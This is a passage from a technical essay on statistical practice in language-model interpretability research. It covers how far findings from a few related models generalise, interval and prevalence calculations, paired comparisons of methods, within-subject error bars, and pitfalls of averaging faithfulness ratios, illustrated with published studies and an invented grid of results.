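Noël's coefficients come from four models in one family, so the estimate of the variance between models has only three degrees of freedom, as in the invented grid. The framings were also designed rather than sampled from what researchers write, and a more uniform set would have produced a smaller framing effect. Noël argues that the set is no more varied than actual practice, because the two published correlations fall within the range of the 36 pairs. Repeating the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four sizes of OLMo-2 again gave both positive and negative correlations. Models accounted for 3.2% of the variance for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, and the framing-by-model component was 7.7 and 2.1 times the item-by-model component, respectively. The framing-by-model component was larger than the variance between models in all three families, but the figures of 0.8% and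 13.4 apply only to the Qwen2.5 models.

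## What can a handful of related models say about other models?

The across-model standard error of 3.87 is calculated as if models A to D were independent draws from a population of models. Interpretability researchers rarely choose models that way. They need the weights, so they use models they can download and run on their hardware, and several often come from the same developer.

Trott asks which population a handful of related models represents. He defines a model instance as an architecture with particular initial parameters, trained on a particular dataset, and finds no clear principles for what would count as a representative sample of instances. Developers build models for specific research or commercial purposes, so even all existing models wouldn't be a representative sample of the possible ones. Cognitive science has a milder version of this problem. It has long relied too heavily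 on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, but cognitive scientists can at least say who belongs to the population.

For the invented grid, "language models in general" could mean new training runs of models A to D, all open models of a similar size, or the models that companies will release next year. A researcher with enough money could sample from the first two populations but not yet from the third, which many readers will care about most.

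### Nine training runs of one model

A finding may generalise to other models in one respect but not in another, so it also matters which respect is meant. Trott lists five respects in which components of two models can correspond: their function, their position in the network, when they appear in training, their relations to other components, and their geometry in the weights.

Trott tested two of these on previous-token heads, attention heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one. He used Pythia, a family of open models built for research, which includes nine training runs for each of several sizes, with the same training data but different random seeds. For all nine runs at four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, he measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token in ten English stories at 16 points in training.

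In nearly all runs, previous-token heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depends only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance across all 36 models. In larger models the heads appeared slightly earlier, and their attention to the preceding token rose more steeply and peaked higher.

The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and models of different sizes agreed little beyond a weak peak in the middle layers. A claim like "the previous-token head is in layer 3" may therefore be false for the same model trained with a different seed. Trott selected the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so the study doesn't show that their function carries over.

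Trott deliberately chose a simple component and closely related models, reasoning that findings that don't generalise there are unlikely to generalise anywhere. A positive result in this easy case doesn't show whether findings generalise in harder ones. In particular, the spread of results across seeds gives no information about the spread across model families.

Suppose the researcher retrains model A with nine seeds, and the nine mean losses average 20 points with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.33 and the 95% interval is 20 ± 0.8. This is a good estimate of what another training run of model A would show, but models B, C and D, with losses of 14, 8 and 2 points, are far outside the interval. All nine runs share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, so the contribution of these to the loss is the same in every run and can't add to the spread. With 90 seeds,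 the standard error would shrink to 0.11, but the interval would still be centered near 20.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, follows Trott's advice within these limits. It repeats its experiments across the seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and its full analysis on the 410-million-parameter model. It leaves other families, such as OLMo 2, for future work.

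### The arithmetic of few models

Even if the models were independent, four would be a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 3.18 standard errors to either side with four models, 4.30 with three, and 12.7 with two.

A sign test uses only the direction of each model's effect, so it doesn't require an estimate of the standard deviation. If the chosen heads mattered no more than random ones, each model's mean loss would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Four models would then all have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. For five models the probability is 0.0625, and for six it is 0.031. Even if all the models agree, a study therefore needs at least six of them to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effects are.

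The t-test also uses the sizes of the effects. For the grid it gives t = 11/3.87 = 2.84 and p = 0.07. If the four means were 12, 11, 11 and 10, the interval would be 11 ± 1.3 and the result would be clearly significant. The t-test can give such a result with four models because it assumes that model means are normally distributed, which nobody can check with four values.

Both tests are about the average over a population of models. Someone who works with a fifth model wants to know what will happen in that one. If it comes from the same population, its mean loss on the same five tasks should lie within the prediction interval

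$$\bar{y} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{M}}$$

where M is the number of models tested and s is the standard deviation of their means. The 1 under the root represents the new model's own deviation from the average, and the 1/M represents the uncertainty about that average. For the grid this gives

$$11 \pm 3.18 \times 7.75 \times \sqrt{1.25} = 11 \pm 27.6$$

or −16.6 to 38.6. Ablating the chosen heads in a fifth model could cost 39 points more than ablating random ones, or 17 points less. The earlier results hardly narrow it down.

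Testing a very large number of models would narrow the interval only to 11 ± 15.2, assuming the standard deviation stayed the same. The remaining width reflects how much models differ, and only a better understanding of why they differ could reduce it.

### How many models have the effect?

Many interpretability claims are about how common an effect is across models rather than its average. The claim that language models contain a certain circuit is one example. The matching estimand is prevalence, the share of models in the population that have the effect.

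If the prevalence is p, the chance that n independent models all have the effect is $p^n$. The lowest prevalence that would still produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is a one-sided 95% lower bound. For 12 models out of 12 it is 78%. To claim that at least 90% of models have the effect, a researcher would need 29 models without an exception.

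The table shows how these quantities change with the number of models. The two intervals are in units of the standard deviation of the model means. The last two columns apply when every model shows the effect in the same direction.

| Models | Multiplier | Interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new model | Sign-test p | Lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±2.48 | ±4.97 | 0.25 | 37% |
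| 4 | 3.18 | ±1.59 | ±3.56 | 0.125 | 47% |
| 6 | 2.57 | ±1.05 | ±2.78 | 0.031 | 61% |
| 12 | 2.20 | ±0.64 | ±2.29 | 0.0005 | 78% |
| 30 | 2.05 | ±0.37 | ±2.08 | <0.0001 | 90% |

Prevalence doesn't require normally distributed effects, and one model with an enormous effect can't dominate it. However, the researcher has to decide what counts as having the effect, preferably before seeing the results. For example, Model D's mean loss is 2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 5.7 for tasks of this kind. If any positive mean counts, four of four models have the effect and the lower bound on prevalence is 47%. If the interval has to exclude zero, three of four do and the bound falls to 25%.

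### Twelve models from three families

Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models. They describe function vector heads as more important for learning from examples in all 12, which gives the bound of 78%. But the smallest model showed little difference between the two kinds of head. If it is not counted as showing the effect, the count is 11 of 12 and the bound falls to 66%. Both bounds apply only if the models are independent.

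The relationships between the models matter more. The 12 models are seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2 and one Llama 2, and the Pythia models share their training data and most of their design. If all models in a family would show the same result, the study has three independent observations. Three out of three would then give a lower bound of 37% on the share of families in which function vector heads matter more, so that share could still be a minority.

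The truth is probably somewhere between 12 observations and three. For a mean effect, the design effect gives an idea of where. If any two models from the same family have correlation r and models from different families are independent, the variance of the average over these 12 models is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{12}\,[1 + 4.5\,r]$$

The 4.5 is calculated from the family sizes as (7 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/12. With r = 0.5, the 12 models are equivalent to 3.7 independent ones. With r = 1, they are equivalent to only 2.2, which is fewer than the number of families because Pythia alone accounts for seven twelfths of the average. Averaging within each family first would raise this to three.

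Related models also make the error bar misleading because they are too similar to one another. Suppose model means have a variance of 60, as in the grid, with half from differences between families and half from differences between models within a family. A researcher who tests four models could choose them in different ways.

| Four models tested | True standard error | Standard error the researcher would typically calculate |
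|---|---|---|
| One from each of four families | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Four from one family | 6.12 | 2.74 |

When four models come from one family, averaging them doesn't remove the family's own deviation, so the true error is larger than it would be for four unrelated models. The calculated error is smaller, because a deviation shared by all four doesn't add to their spread. The error bar would be less than half as long as it should be.

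An average would also depend on which model sizes Yin and Steinhardt chose, because the effect grows with size. In one version of the experiment, they ablated induction heads but spared the top function vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this did about as much damage as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still did a lot of damage. Half of the 12 models have at least 1 billion parameters. If they had replaced the smaller half with larger models, the average gap would probably have been wider.

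The slope of the effect against the logarithm of model size is a better estimand here. It still has to be estimated within model families, because the only Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters and any peculiarity of that family could be mistaken for an effect of size. Llama 2 may have such a peculiarity, since its heads had unusually low function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest this may be due to its architecture, but they couldn't test that with only one Llama model. They take the trend with size as evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different models develop the same mechanisms.

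*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads and function vector heads in models outside those three families. Its grown models gain layers during training, and its looped models apply some layers repeatedly. Ablating induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in these models than in an ordinary baseline. In two of them, induction heads also became more important than function vector heads for predicting tokens late in a long text.

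This is only partly a counterexample. Yin and Steinhardt had also measured how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones, and on that measure induction heads mattered more in all but their smaller models. But the new result does show that architecture affects how much a model relies on induction heads, and the original 12 models barely varied in architecture.

### When more families are tested

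In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested published steering methods on models that the original studies had not included. One method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability is higher at the model's last layer than at an earlier one. The original DoLa study used only Llama 1 models.

Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models. The table gives the score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of probability the model assigns to the true answers.

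| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 41 | 52 | +11 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37 | 52 | +15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43 | 44 | +1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| OLMo 7B | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58 | 51 | −7 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63 | 46 | −17 |

The average change is 0.3 points, with a 95% interval of ±6.2 if the ten models are treated as independent. Even this interval describes the results badly, because six of the models changed by a point or less and the other four changed a lot, in both directions. An error bar across several sizes of Llama 1 would not have shown this variation.

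The number of families in the table depends on how the models are grouped. Da Silva and colleagues count seven, treating each generation of Llama as its own family, while grouping by developer would give five. Llama 1 behaves differently from its successors in the table, which is some support for their choice, but another method might divide the models differently.

They also tested function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 11 tasks. In this method, a researcher extracts a vector from a model that has seen examples of a task, then adds it to the model's activations when there are no examples. If this works, the model should do about as well as it does with examples. With settings like those of the original study, the vector recovered at least 90% of the model's five-example accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over layers, numbers of heads and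 vector strengths raised that share to 52%. In about a quarter of combinations, even the best settings recovered less than half of the accuracy.

These percentages are also prevalences, but over cells rather than models. They are probably somewhat optimistic, because each score is the best result from many settings, measured on only 50 test items.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for model properties that predict where the methods fail, such as number of layers, attention type and vocabulary size, but found no clear pattern. This makes it hard to correct an overly general claim by narrowing it, because an author can't say in advance which kinds of model it should apply to.

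Other results have generalized better across models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats part of its analysis on one model each from Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen. All four had the proposed kinds of attention head, and in all four, ablating one kind impaired the other. Four out of four gives a lower bound of 47% on the share of models that would show this result, and these four models at least come from different developers.

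Sometimes only part of a finding holds across models. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), ablating induction heads made models worse at recognising examples that contained a pattern. On examples without a pattern, a Qwen model showed the opposite trend to Llama 3.1. Averaging the two models' results on those examples would suggest that induction heads make little difference.

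### Adding families to the regression

Researchers who evaluate many models have begun to include model family as a separate level in their statistics. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested open models on maths problems in 15 languages. Their regression includes random effects for each family, each model within a family, and each version of a model (with reasoning switched on or off). The family effect represents what related models have in common, such as their training text. It also prevents the regression from treating many models from one developer as independent observations.

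Enevoldsen and colleagues preferred model families that come in a wide range of sizes, so that they could estimate the effect of size by comparing models that share an architecture and training data.

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) regressed exam accuracy on model size. They gave each model family its own slope as well as its own baseline, because some families may improve faster with size than others. They write that the intervals would be too narrow without these terms.

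The estimated slopes ranged from 0.08 for Apertus to 0.57 for Gemma, on a log-odds scale. The 95% interval for the average slope ran from about 0.1 to 0.7. More exam questions would hardly narrow this interval, since much of the uncertainty comes from having only six families. Four of the six slopes are also weak evidence individually, because those families had only two sizes in the analysis and each slope is in effect a line through two points.

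*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that adding model families makes the average more precise, but that the average may not apply to any one family if the effect differs between them. A developer who wants to know how much a larger Apertus would gain should look at Apertus's own slope, even if it is uncertain, and not only at the average slope, which is several times as steep.

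Three families are also too few to estimate a family effect well. For Yin and Steinhardt's grid, the variance between families would have two degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval based on the family averages would extend 4.30 standard errors on each side of the mean. Adding a family term to the regression would show this uncertainty, but reducing it would require more families.

### Is an across-model error bar worth having?

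One response is to omit the error bar. A standard error across models estimates how much the result would vary if the models were drawn again, so it has no clear meaning if nobody can say how to draw another four. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), which gives questionnaires to models from several developers, takes roughly this position. Its models share training text, similar training recipes and sometimes ancestry, since developers train some models on the outputs of others. The study therefore focuses on how many models agree, how each model changes between conditions, and whether the changes have the same sign.

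The argument for keeping the error bar is that readers will generalise anyway. Someone who reads that four models lose 11 points on average will expect a similar loss from a fifth, and an interval of −1.3 to 23.3 corrects that expectation better than a sentence about limitations. On this view, the bar shows the minimum uncertainty, and the real uncertainty is likely to be larger because related models usually resemble one another more than models in general do.

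The bar is not a guaranteed minimum, however. An author who picks very different models, such as the smallest and largest available, may get more spread than a random sample would have. Four models can also have similar means by luck.

The error bar is much more useful for ruling out a general claim than for establishing one. In the grid, the interval includes zero even if we generously assume that the four models are independent, which is a good reason not to claim a positive average effect in language models generally. If the interval had excluded zero, a reader would still need to know how closely the models are related before drawing any conclusion about others.

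Trott considers two reasons why interpretability findings might not need to generalise. Researchers might only want to describe particular models, or automated tools might make it easy to analyse every new model from scratch. He replies that the field mostly looks for general mechanisms, and that even with automation, researchers would need a theory of how models resemble and differ from one another to make sense of the results. But someone who only has to decide whether to trust one deployed model would do better to run the experiment on that model than to extrapolate from four others.

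### Options for an author with three models

Many research groups can't afford to test 12 families. Suppose the researcher has only models A, B and C. Their mean loss is 14 points with a standard error of 3.46, and the 95% interval is 14 ± 14.9. That interval is so wide that it is nearly useless as a statement about models in general.

The individual results are much more informative. For tasks of this kind, the mean losses are 20 ± 4.5 points for model A, 14 ± 3.7 for B and 8 ± 4.5 for C. All three intervals exclude zero. The author can report that the chosen heads mattered more than random ones in each of the three models, with mean losses between 8 and 20 points. That claim doesn't depend on any assumption about a population of models, and a reader can see how much the effect varies.

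The author can also treat the models as replications by developing the analysis on one model, fixing the rule for choosing heads, the ablation method and the criterion for success, and then applying all three unchanged to the other models. The study of hierarchical structure did this with its four additional models, using the same threshold for selecting heads and the same random-head control. The first model shouldn't count towards the prevalence, because the author developed the hypothesis on it and might have dropped the idea if the effect had been absent. Three models therefore give two replications and a lower bound of 22% on the prevalence.

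Replications on the same tasks are not fully independent, because they share whatever is unusual about those tasks. Using some new tasks for the second and third models would reduce this dependence but make effect sizes harder to compare.

When choosing models, adding a third family is usually more useful than adding a third size from the same family. The exception is a claim about size itself, which needs several sizes within at least one family and preferably two.

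Finally, the author can limit the claim to the models tested. "In three open models with up to 8 billion parameters" is less exciting in a title than "in language models", but the results support it.

### How often do claims go further than the evidence?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them, placing both on a ladder with three rungs. The first rung covers evidence that two things go together, as when a probe can read a concept from a model's activations. The second covers evidence that changing one thing changes another, as in an ablation. The third covers what would have happened in a particular case, as well as claims that a mechanism is necessary or the only one. A claim such as "the model encodes X" falls on the third rung, even if the only evidence is a probe.

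The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest more than the method had established (95% interval 44% to 63%). Joshi and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole papers, because each paper contributed nearly four claims on average and an author's style probably affects all the claims in a paper. Treating the claims as independent would have given a narrower interval of about 46% to 61%.

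The wider interval still leaves out an important source of error, the classification of the claims. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original classification under human supervision. When Joshi and colleagues reran it with a fixed prompt, it classified only 41.9% of claims as having a gap, which is below the lower end of the interval. Seven language models agreed only moderately about which rung a claim's wording belonged on. Joshi and colleagues also recalculated the share of claims with a gap after excluding cases that rest only on customary phrases such as "the circuit", and got 47%. They call the study a pilot and warn against using it as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

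The audit measured the causal strength of claims, so it doesn't show how many papers generalise to too many models. Joshi and colleagues say that researchers commonly generalise findings from a single data distribution beyond what they tested, but they give no count. The last item on their checklist is for authors to state what a finding applies to "and not beyond". The sample answer is GPT-2 small on English subject–verb agreement, excluding larger models, other languages and other tasks.

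## How should two methods be compared on the same models and tasks?

Four models give only a rough estimate of a method's average effect across language models. They can still be enough to establish which of two methods has the larger effect, because whatever makes a model unusual often affects both methods' results similarly.

Suppose the researcher has a second rule for choosing attention heads. On the same four models and five tasks, the researcher ablates the heads this rule picks and again records the loss beyond that from ablating random heads.

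| | A | B | C | D | Grand mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ablation | 20 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 3.87 | −1.3 to 23.3 |
| Second ablation | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 8.5 | 3.75 | −3.4 to 20.4 |
| Difference | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 1.6 to 3.4 |

The first ablation reduces accuracy more than the second in every model, by 2 or 3 points. The four differences have a standard deviation of 0.58, so the standard error of their mean is 0.58/√4 = 0.29. With the multiplier of 3.18 for four values, the interval for the mean difference is 2.5 ± 0.9 points. If a paper instead plotted the two grand means with their across-model intervals, the bars would overlap along most of their length, and many readers would wrongly conclude that the ablations are indistinguishable.

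### The variance of a difference

Let u and v be the grand means of the two ablations, and let u′ and v′ be their deviations from their own expected values. The variance of the difference is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(u-v) = \mathrm{E}[(u'-v')^2] = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(v) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)$$

The covariance is positive if repetitions that give a high u also tend to give a high v. That is likely here, because a new draw of models that rely heavily on a few heads would raise both means. The products of each model's deviations under the two ablations add up to 174. Dividing this sum by 3 and then by the number of models gives a covariance of 14.50 between the two grand means. The variance of the difference is 15.00 + 14.08 − 2 × 14.50 = 0.08, and its square root is 0.29, as before.

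Someone who has only the two separate standard errors can't include the covariance. Treating the two means as independent gives a standard error of √29.08 = 5.39 for the difference, almost 19 times too large.

No rule for reading separate bars can fix this, because the bars don't show how the two methods' results are correlated across models. If the second ablation's means for models A to D were 0, 5, 12 and 17, neither bar would change, but the differences would be 20, 9, −4 and −15, and the interval would be 2.5 ± 24.3. With standard errors of 3.87 and 3.75 for the two methods, the standard error of the difference can be anywhere between 0.12 and 7.63, depending on the correlation.

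Miller recommends that authors who compare models print a table of pairwise differences with their standard errors, intervals and correlations. The same advice works for methods. If r is the correlation between two methods' results, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\,\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller reports a reduction of a third in his worked example, but his formula gives a half. In the invented grid, r is 0.998. A reader who saw r rounded to 1.00 would calculate a standard error of 0.12, so it is safer to print the standard error of the difference directly.

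Pairing doesn't always make the interval shorter. If one method works best in the models where the other fails, the covariance is negative and the paired standard error is correctly larger than the unpaired one. Four pairs also leave only 3 degrees of freedom, compared with 6 for two separate groups of four, which raises the multiplier from 2.45 to 3.18.

The interval of 1.6 to 3.4 is for claims about new models on the same five tasks. For any other claim, the researcher can subtract one grid from the other cell by cell and apply the earlier formulas to the 20 differences. The earlier warning about related models still applies, since four models from one family might all show a difference that would be reversed in another family.

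### Error bars made for comparisons

Psychologists have the same problem when they test each person under several conditions. Loftus and Masson (1994), in *Using Confidence Intervals in Within-Subject Designs*, invented an experiment in which ten people try to recall lists of 20 words, shown for 1, 2 or 5 seconds per word. The averages are 11.0, 13.0 and 14.2 words. The people differ enormously, with personal averages between 2 and 23, but every one of them recalls more words at 5 seconds than at 1. (One of them recalls 25 words from a list of 20, which doesn't affect the argument.)

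Ordinary 95% intervals for the three averages extend 3.85 words to either side, while Loftus and Masson's within-subject intervals extend 0.52 words. The within-subject intervals are based on the interaction between person and condition, which is the variation left after removing each person's average and each condition's average. Two conditions differ significantly if their averages are more than √2 × 0.52 = 0.74 words apart.

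Cousineau (2005), in *Confidence intervals in within-subject designs*, objected that this method requires running an analysis of variance before drawing the graph and gives every condition an error bar of the same length. He instead subtracts each person's average from their results, adds the overall average, and draws ordinary error bars. In the invented grid, models take the place of people, and the overall average is 9.75.

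| | Model's own average | First ablation, adjusted | Second ablation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| Model B | 13 | 10.75 | 8.75 |
| Model C | 6.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| Model D | 1 | 10.75 | 8.75 |
| Mean | 9.75 | 11 | 8.5 |

For example, model A's 20 becomes 20 − 18.5 + 9.75 = 11.25. Each ablation's mean stays the same, but the standard deviation in each column falls to 0.29 and the standard error to 0.14.

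That is too small, as Morey (2008), in *Confidence Intervals from Normalized Data*, pointed out. A model's own average contains part of the error in each of its results, so subtracting it removes some error along with the model's level. If the two results have independent errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted first result has the error

$$e_1 - \frac{e_1+e_2}{2} = \frac{e_1-e_2}{2}$$

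whose variance is only $\sigma^2/2$. With M methods, the remaining variance is $\sigma^2(M-1)/M$, so Morey multiplies the variance by M/(M − 1). For the two ablations this doubles the variance and raises the standard error from 0.14 to 0.20. The bars become 11 ± 0.65 and 8.5 ± 0.65, and √2 × 0.20 gives the correct 0.29 for the difference. With two conditions, the corrected bars are identical to Loftus and Masson's. With more, they have the same squared length on average, apart from a slightly larger multiplier.

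These bars are only good for comparing conditions. The across-model interval for the mean loss under the second ablation is −3.4 to 20.4, but the corrected bar runs only from 7.9 to 9.1, and a reader could easily mistake it for the range of the mean loss in other models. Loftus and Masson warn that their interval is not a "bona-fide confidence interval" for the level of any condition, because it leaves out the differences between people. When both the level and the comparison matter, Baguley (2011), in *Calculating and graphing within-subject confidence intervals for ANOVA*, suggests a two-tiered bar, with one tier for each.

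The usual within-subject bars also treat only one factor as random. Politzer-Ahles (2017), in *An extension of within-subject confidence intervals to models with crossed random effects*, simulated an experiment that crosses people with words, much as the grid crosses models with tasks. On the same data, the bars overlapped substantially when calculated from each person's averages but not when calculated from each word's averages. Politzer-Ahles proposes fitting a mixed model with random effects for both factors, adding the overall average to the residuals, and bootstrapping the result.

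With two methods, the author can plot the difference with its own interval, so adjusted bars are unnecessary. They become useful when there are many methods. Eight methods, for example, have 28 pairwise differences, which are hard to take in on one plot.

### Do sparse autoencoders improve probes?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The main results are for Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary probes use the model's activations at the last token, while the sparse-autoencoder probes use only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activation differs most between the two classes.

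In one study, researchers picked the best of five ordinary methods for each task by its score on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the candidates. The difference between the two test scores is a paired difference for that task, and it measures what someone would gain from having autoencoder probes available.

With plenty of balanced training data, an autoencoder probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried training sets as small as two examples and classes as unbalanced as 95 to 5, and again found no average improvement. Wrong labels make validation scores unreliable, so to test their effect, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did no better.

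In the other 99 tasks under standard conditions, the same ordinary probe won both selections, so the paired difference is exactly zero. The average over all 113 tasks is therefore about an eighth of the average over the 14. The 113-task average is the right number for deciding whether to add autoencoder probes to a toolkit, but it would mislead someone who planned to use only autoencoder probes. For that decision, Kantamneni and colleagues report a direct comparison, in which autoencoder probes did worse on average in every setting.

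Their figure gives 95% confidence intervals for the mean difference across tasks. If these reflect the spread of the 113 differences, they apply to new tasks of the same kind, using Gemma-2-9B and the same published autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports intervals for a mean difference across tasks, but calculates them by resampling test examples, so they apply only to the four tasks it tested.

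The 113 tasks are not fully independent. Kantamneni and colleagues took 23 of them from one earlier paper and 30 from another, and three involve predicting whether a place is in Manhattan, Brooklyn or the Bronx. If the paired differences have a correlation of just 0.1 between tasks taken from the same earlier paper, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × (23 × 22 + 30 × 29)/113, or 2.2, and an interval that treats the tasks as independent should be 1.5 times as long.

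Wider intervals weaken a negative result as well as a positive one. An interval that includes zero doesn't establish that a method is useless. Baguley notes that one can call an effect negligible only if the interval also excludes every effect large enough to matter, so the upper end of the interval is the part to check here.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a different type of autoencoder. They didn't repeat the tests on shifted data (for example, prompts translated into another language) or the work on interpreting the probes. Autoencoder probes again had no advantage on average, but they did clearly better on a few tasks, which hadn't happened with Gemma.

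Two models are too few for a useful confidence interval across models, so the second is best treated as a replication. A replication makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of Gemma or its autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar gap in artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic regression reached an average F1 score of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The F1 score penalises both misses and false alarms.

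The result of a comparison also depends on how good the baseline is. Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that combine features from all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a random subset of 60 tasks, the share of tasks that autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine tokens, but that drop comes from only about half a dozen tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, concludes that other studies' positive results need not contradict these, because the studies used different representations, classifiers and baselines.

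### When the score is a ratio

Researchers often score a circuit by the share of the model's performance that it recovers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define this share, called faithfulness, as

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m measures performance, such as how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. N is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with all components ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

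Scores can exceed 1, for instance when the ablated components pushed the model away from the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.20 and 3.48 for circuits that handle two types of ambiguous sentence. Their average, 1.84, is far from both. Two circuits with scores of 0 and 2 would average 1, a perfect score. Mueller and colleagues therefore offer a second measure based on |1 − f|, where f is the score, which counts scores above 1 as errors too.

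Averaging ratios also causes a problem when a denominator is close to zero. The invented numbers below show performance relative to the empty circuit, so the share is one column divided by the other.

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| Model C | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Model D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.00 |

The mean of the four ratios is 1.35, although the circuit recovers 80% in three of the four models. Model D pulls the mean up this far even though it can barely do the task, which leaves almost nothing for a circuit to recover. The ratio of the means is 7.5/9.1 = 0.82. If the circuit scored −0.3 in model D instead of 0.3, the mean of the ratios would fall to −0.15, but the ratio of the means would fall only to 0.76.

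The ratio of means is a weighted average of the shares, with each model's full performance as its weight. Model A gets 44% of the weight and model D gets 1%. Its approximate standard error comes from the residuals $e_i = c_i - R\,d_i$, where $c_i$ is the circuit's score in model i, $d_i$ is the full model's score and R is the ratio of means:

$$\mathrm{SE}(R) \approx \frac{s_e}{\bar{d}\,\sqrt{M}}$$

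Here $s_e$ is the standard deviation of the residuals and $\bar{d}$ is the average denominator. This gives 0.03, compared with 0.55 for the mean of ratios, though the approximation is rough with four models.

The two averages estimate different things, and the more stable one isn't necessarily the right one to use. A model may have a large denominator only because its outputs are on a larger scale, which is no reason to give it more weight. This objection is weaker within one model, where the scale is the same for all items. A reasonable procedure is to average the numerator and denominator over the items in each cell, calculate one ratio per cell, and then average the ratios with equal weights. The researcher should leave out cells where the full model barely does better than the empty circuit, using a cutoff chosen before seeing how the circuits perform. In MIB, GPT-2 Small answers between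 0% and 9% of questions correctly on five of the six question sets, and Mueller and colleagues advise that a model should generally perform a task well before anyone analyses how it does so.

The order of averaging and dividing has mattered in practice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The original study averaged over prompts before dividing the circuit's score by the full model's, and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Dividing first and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure, and on a few prompts the ratio is tens of thousands of percent.

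*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how much resampling the test items alone changes a circuit's faithfulness, using the gap that 95% of pairs of resamples stay within. The median gap was 5.6 percentage points, but for one version of a task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was about 122, because the full model scored almost the same as the empty circuit.

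An extreme ratio therefore doesn't mean that the circuit is bad. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored single prompts in two small models and found that the worst normalised scores tended to come from prompts with small denominators. On those prompts, the unnormalised gap between the circuit's output and the full model's was usually smaller than on other prompts. Reporting that gap next to the ratio is an easy check.

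A tiny denominator inflates paired differences too, because two circuits in the same model are divided by the same number. In model D, circuits that score 0.3 and 0.2 differ by only 0.1 in performance but by 100 percentage points in the share recovered.

### Many methods, many layers

Comparing more methods creates more chances of a false positive, because the number of pairs grows quickly. Four methods already have six pairwise differences. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models on the same questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair was significant in 19% of the simulations. Independent tests would have given 26%, but tests that share models tend to give false positives together. In his real data on six models, 5 of the 15 pairs were significant before correction and 3 afterwards.

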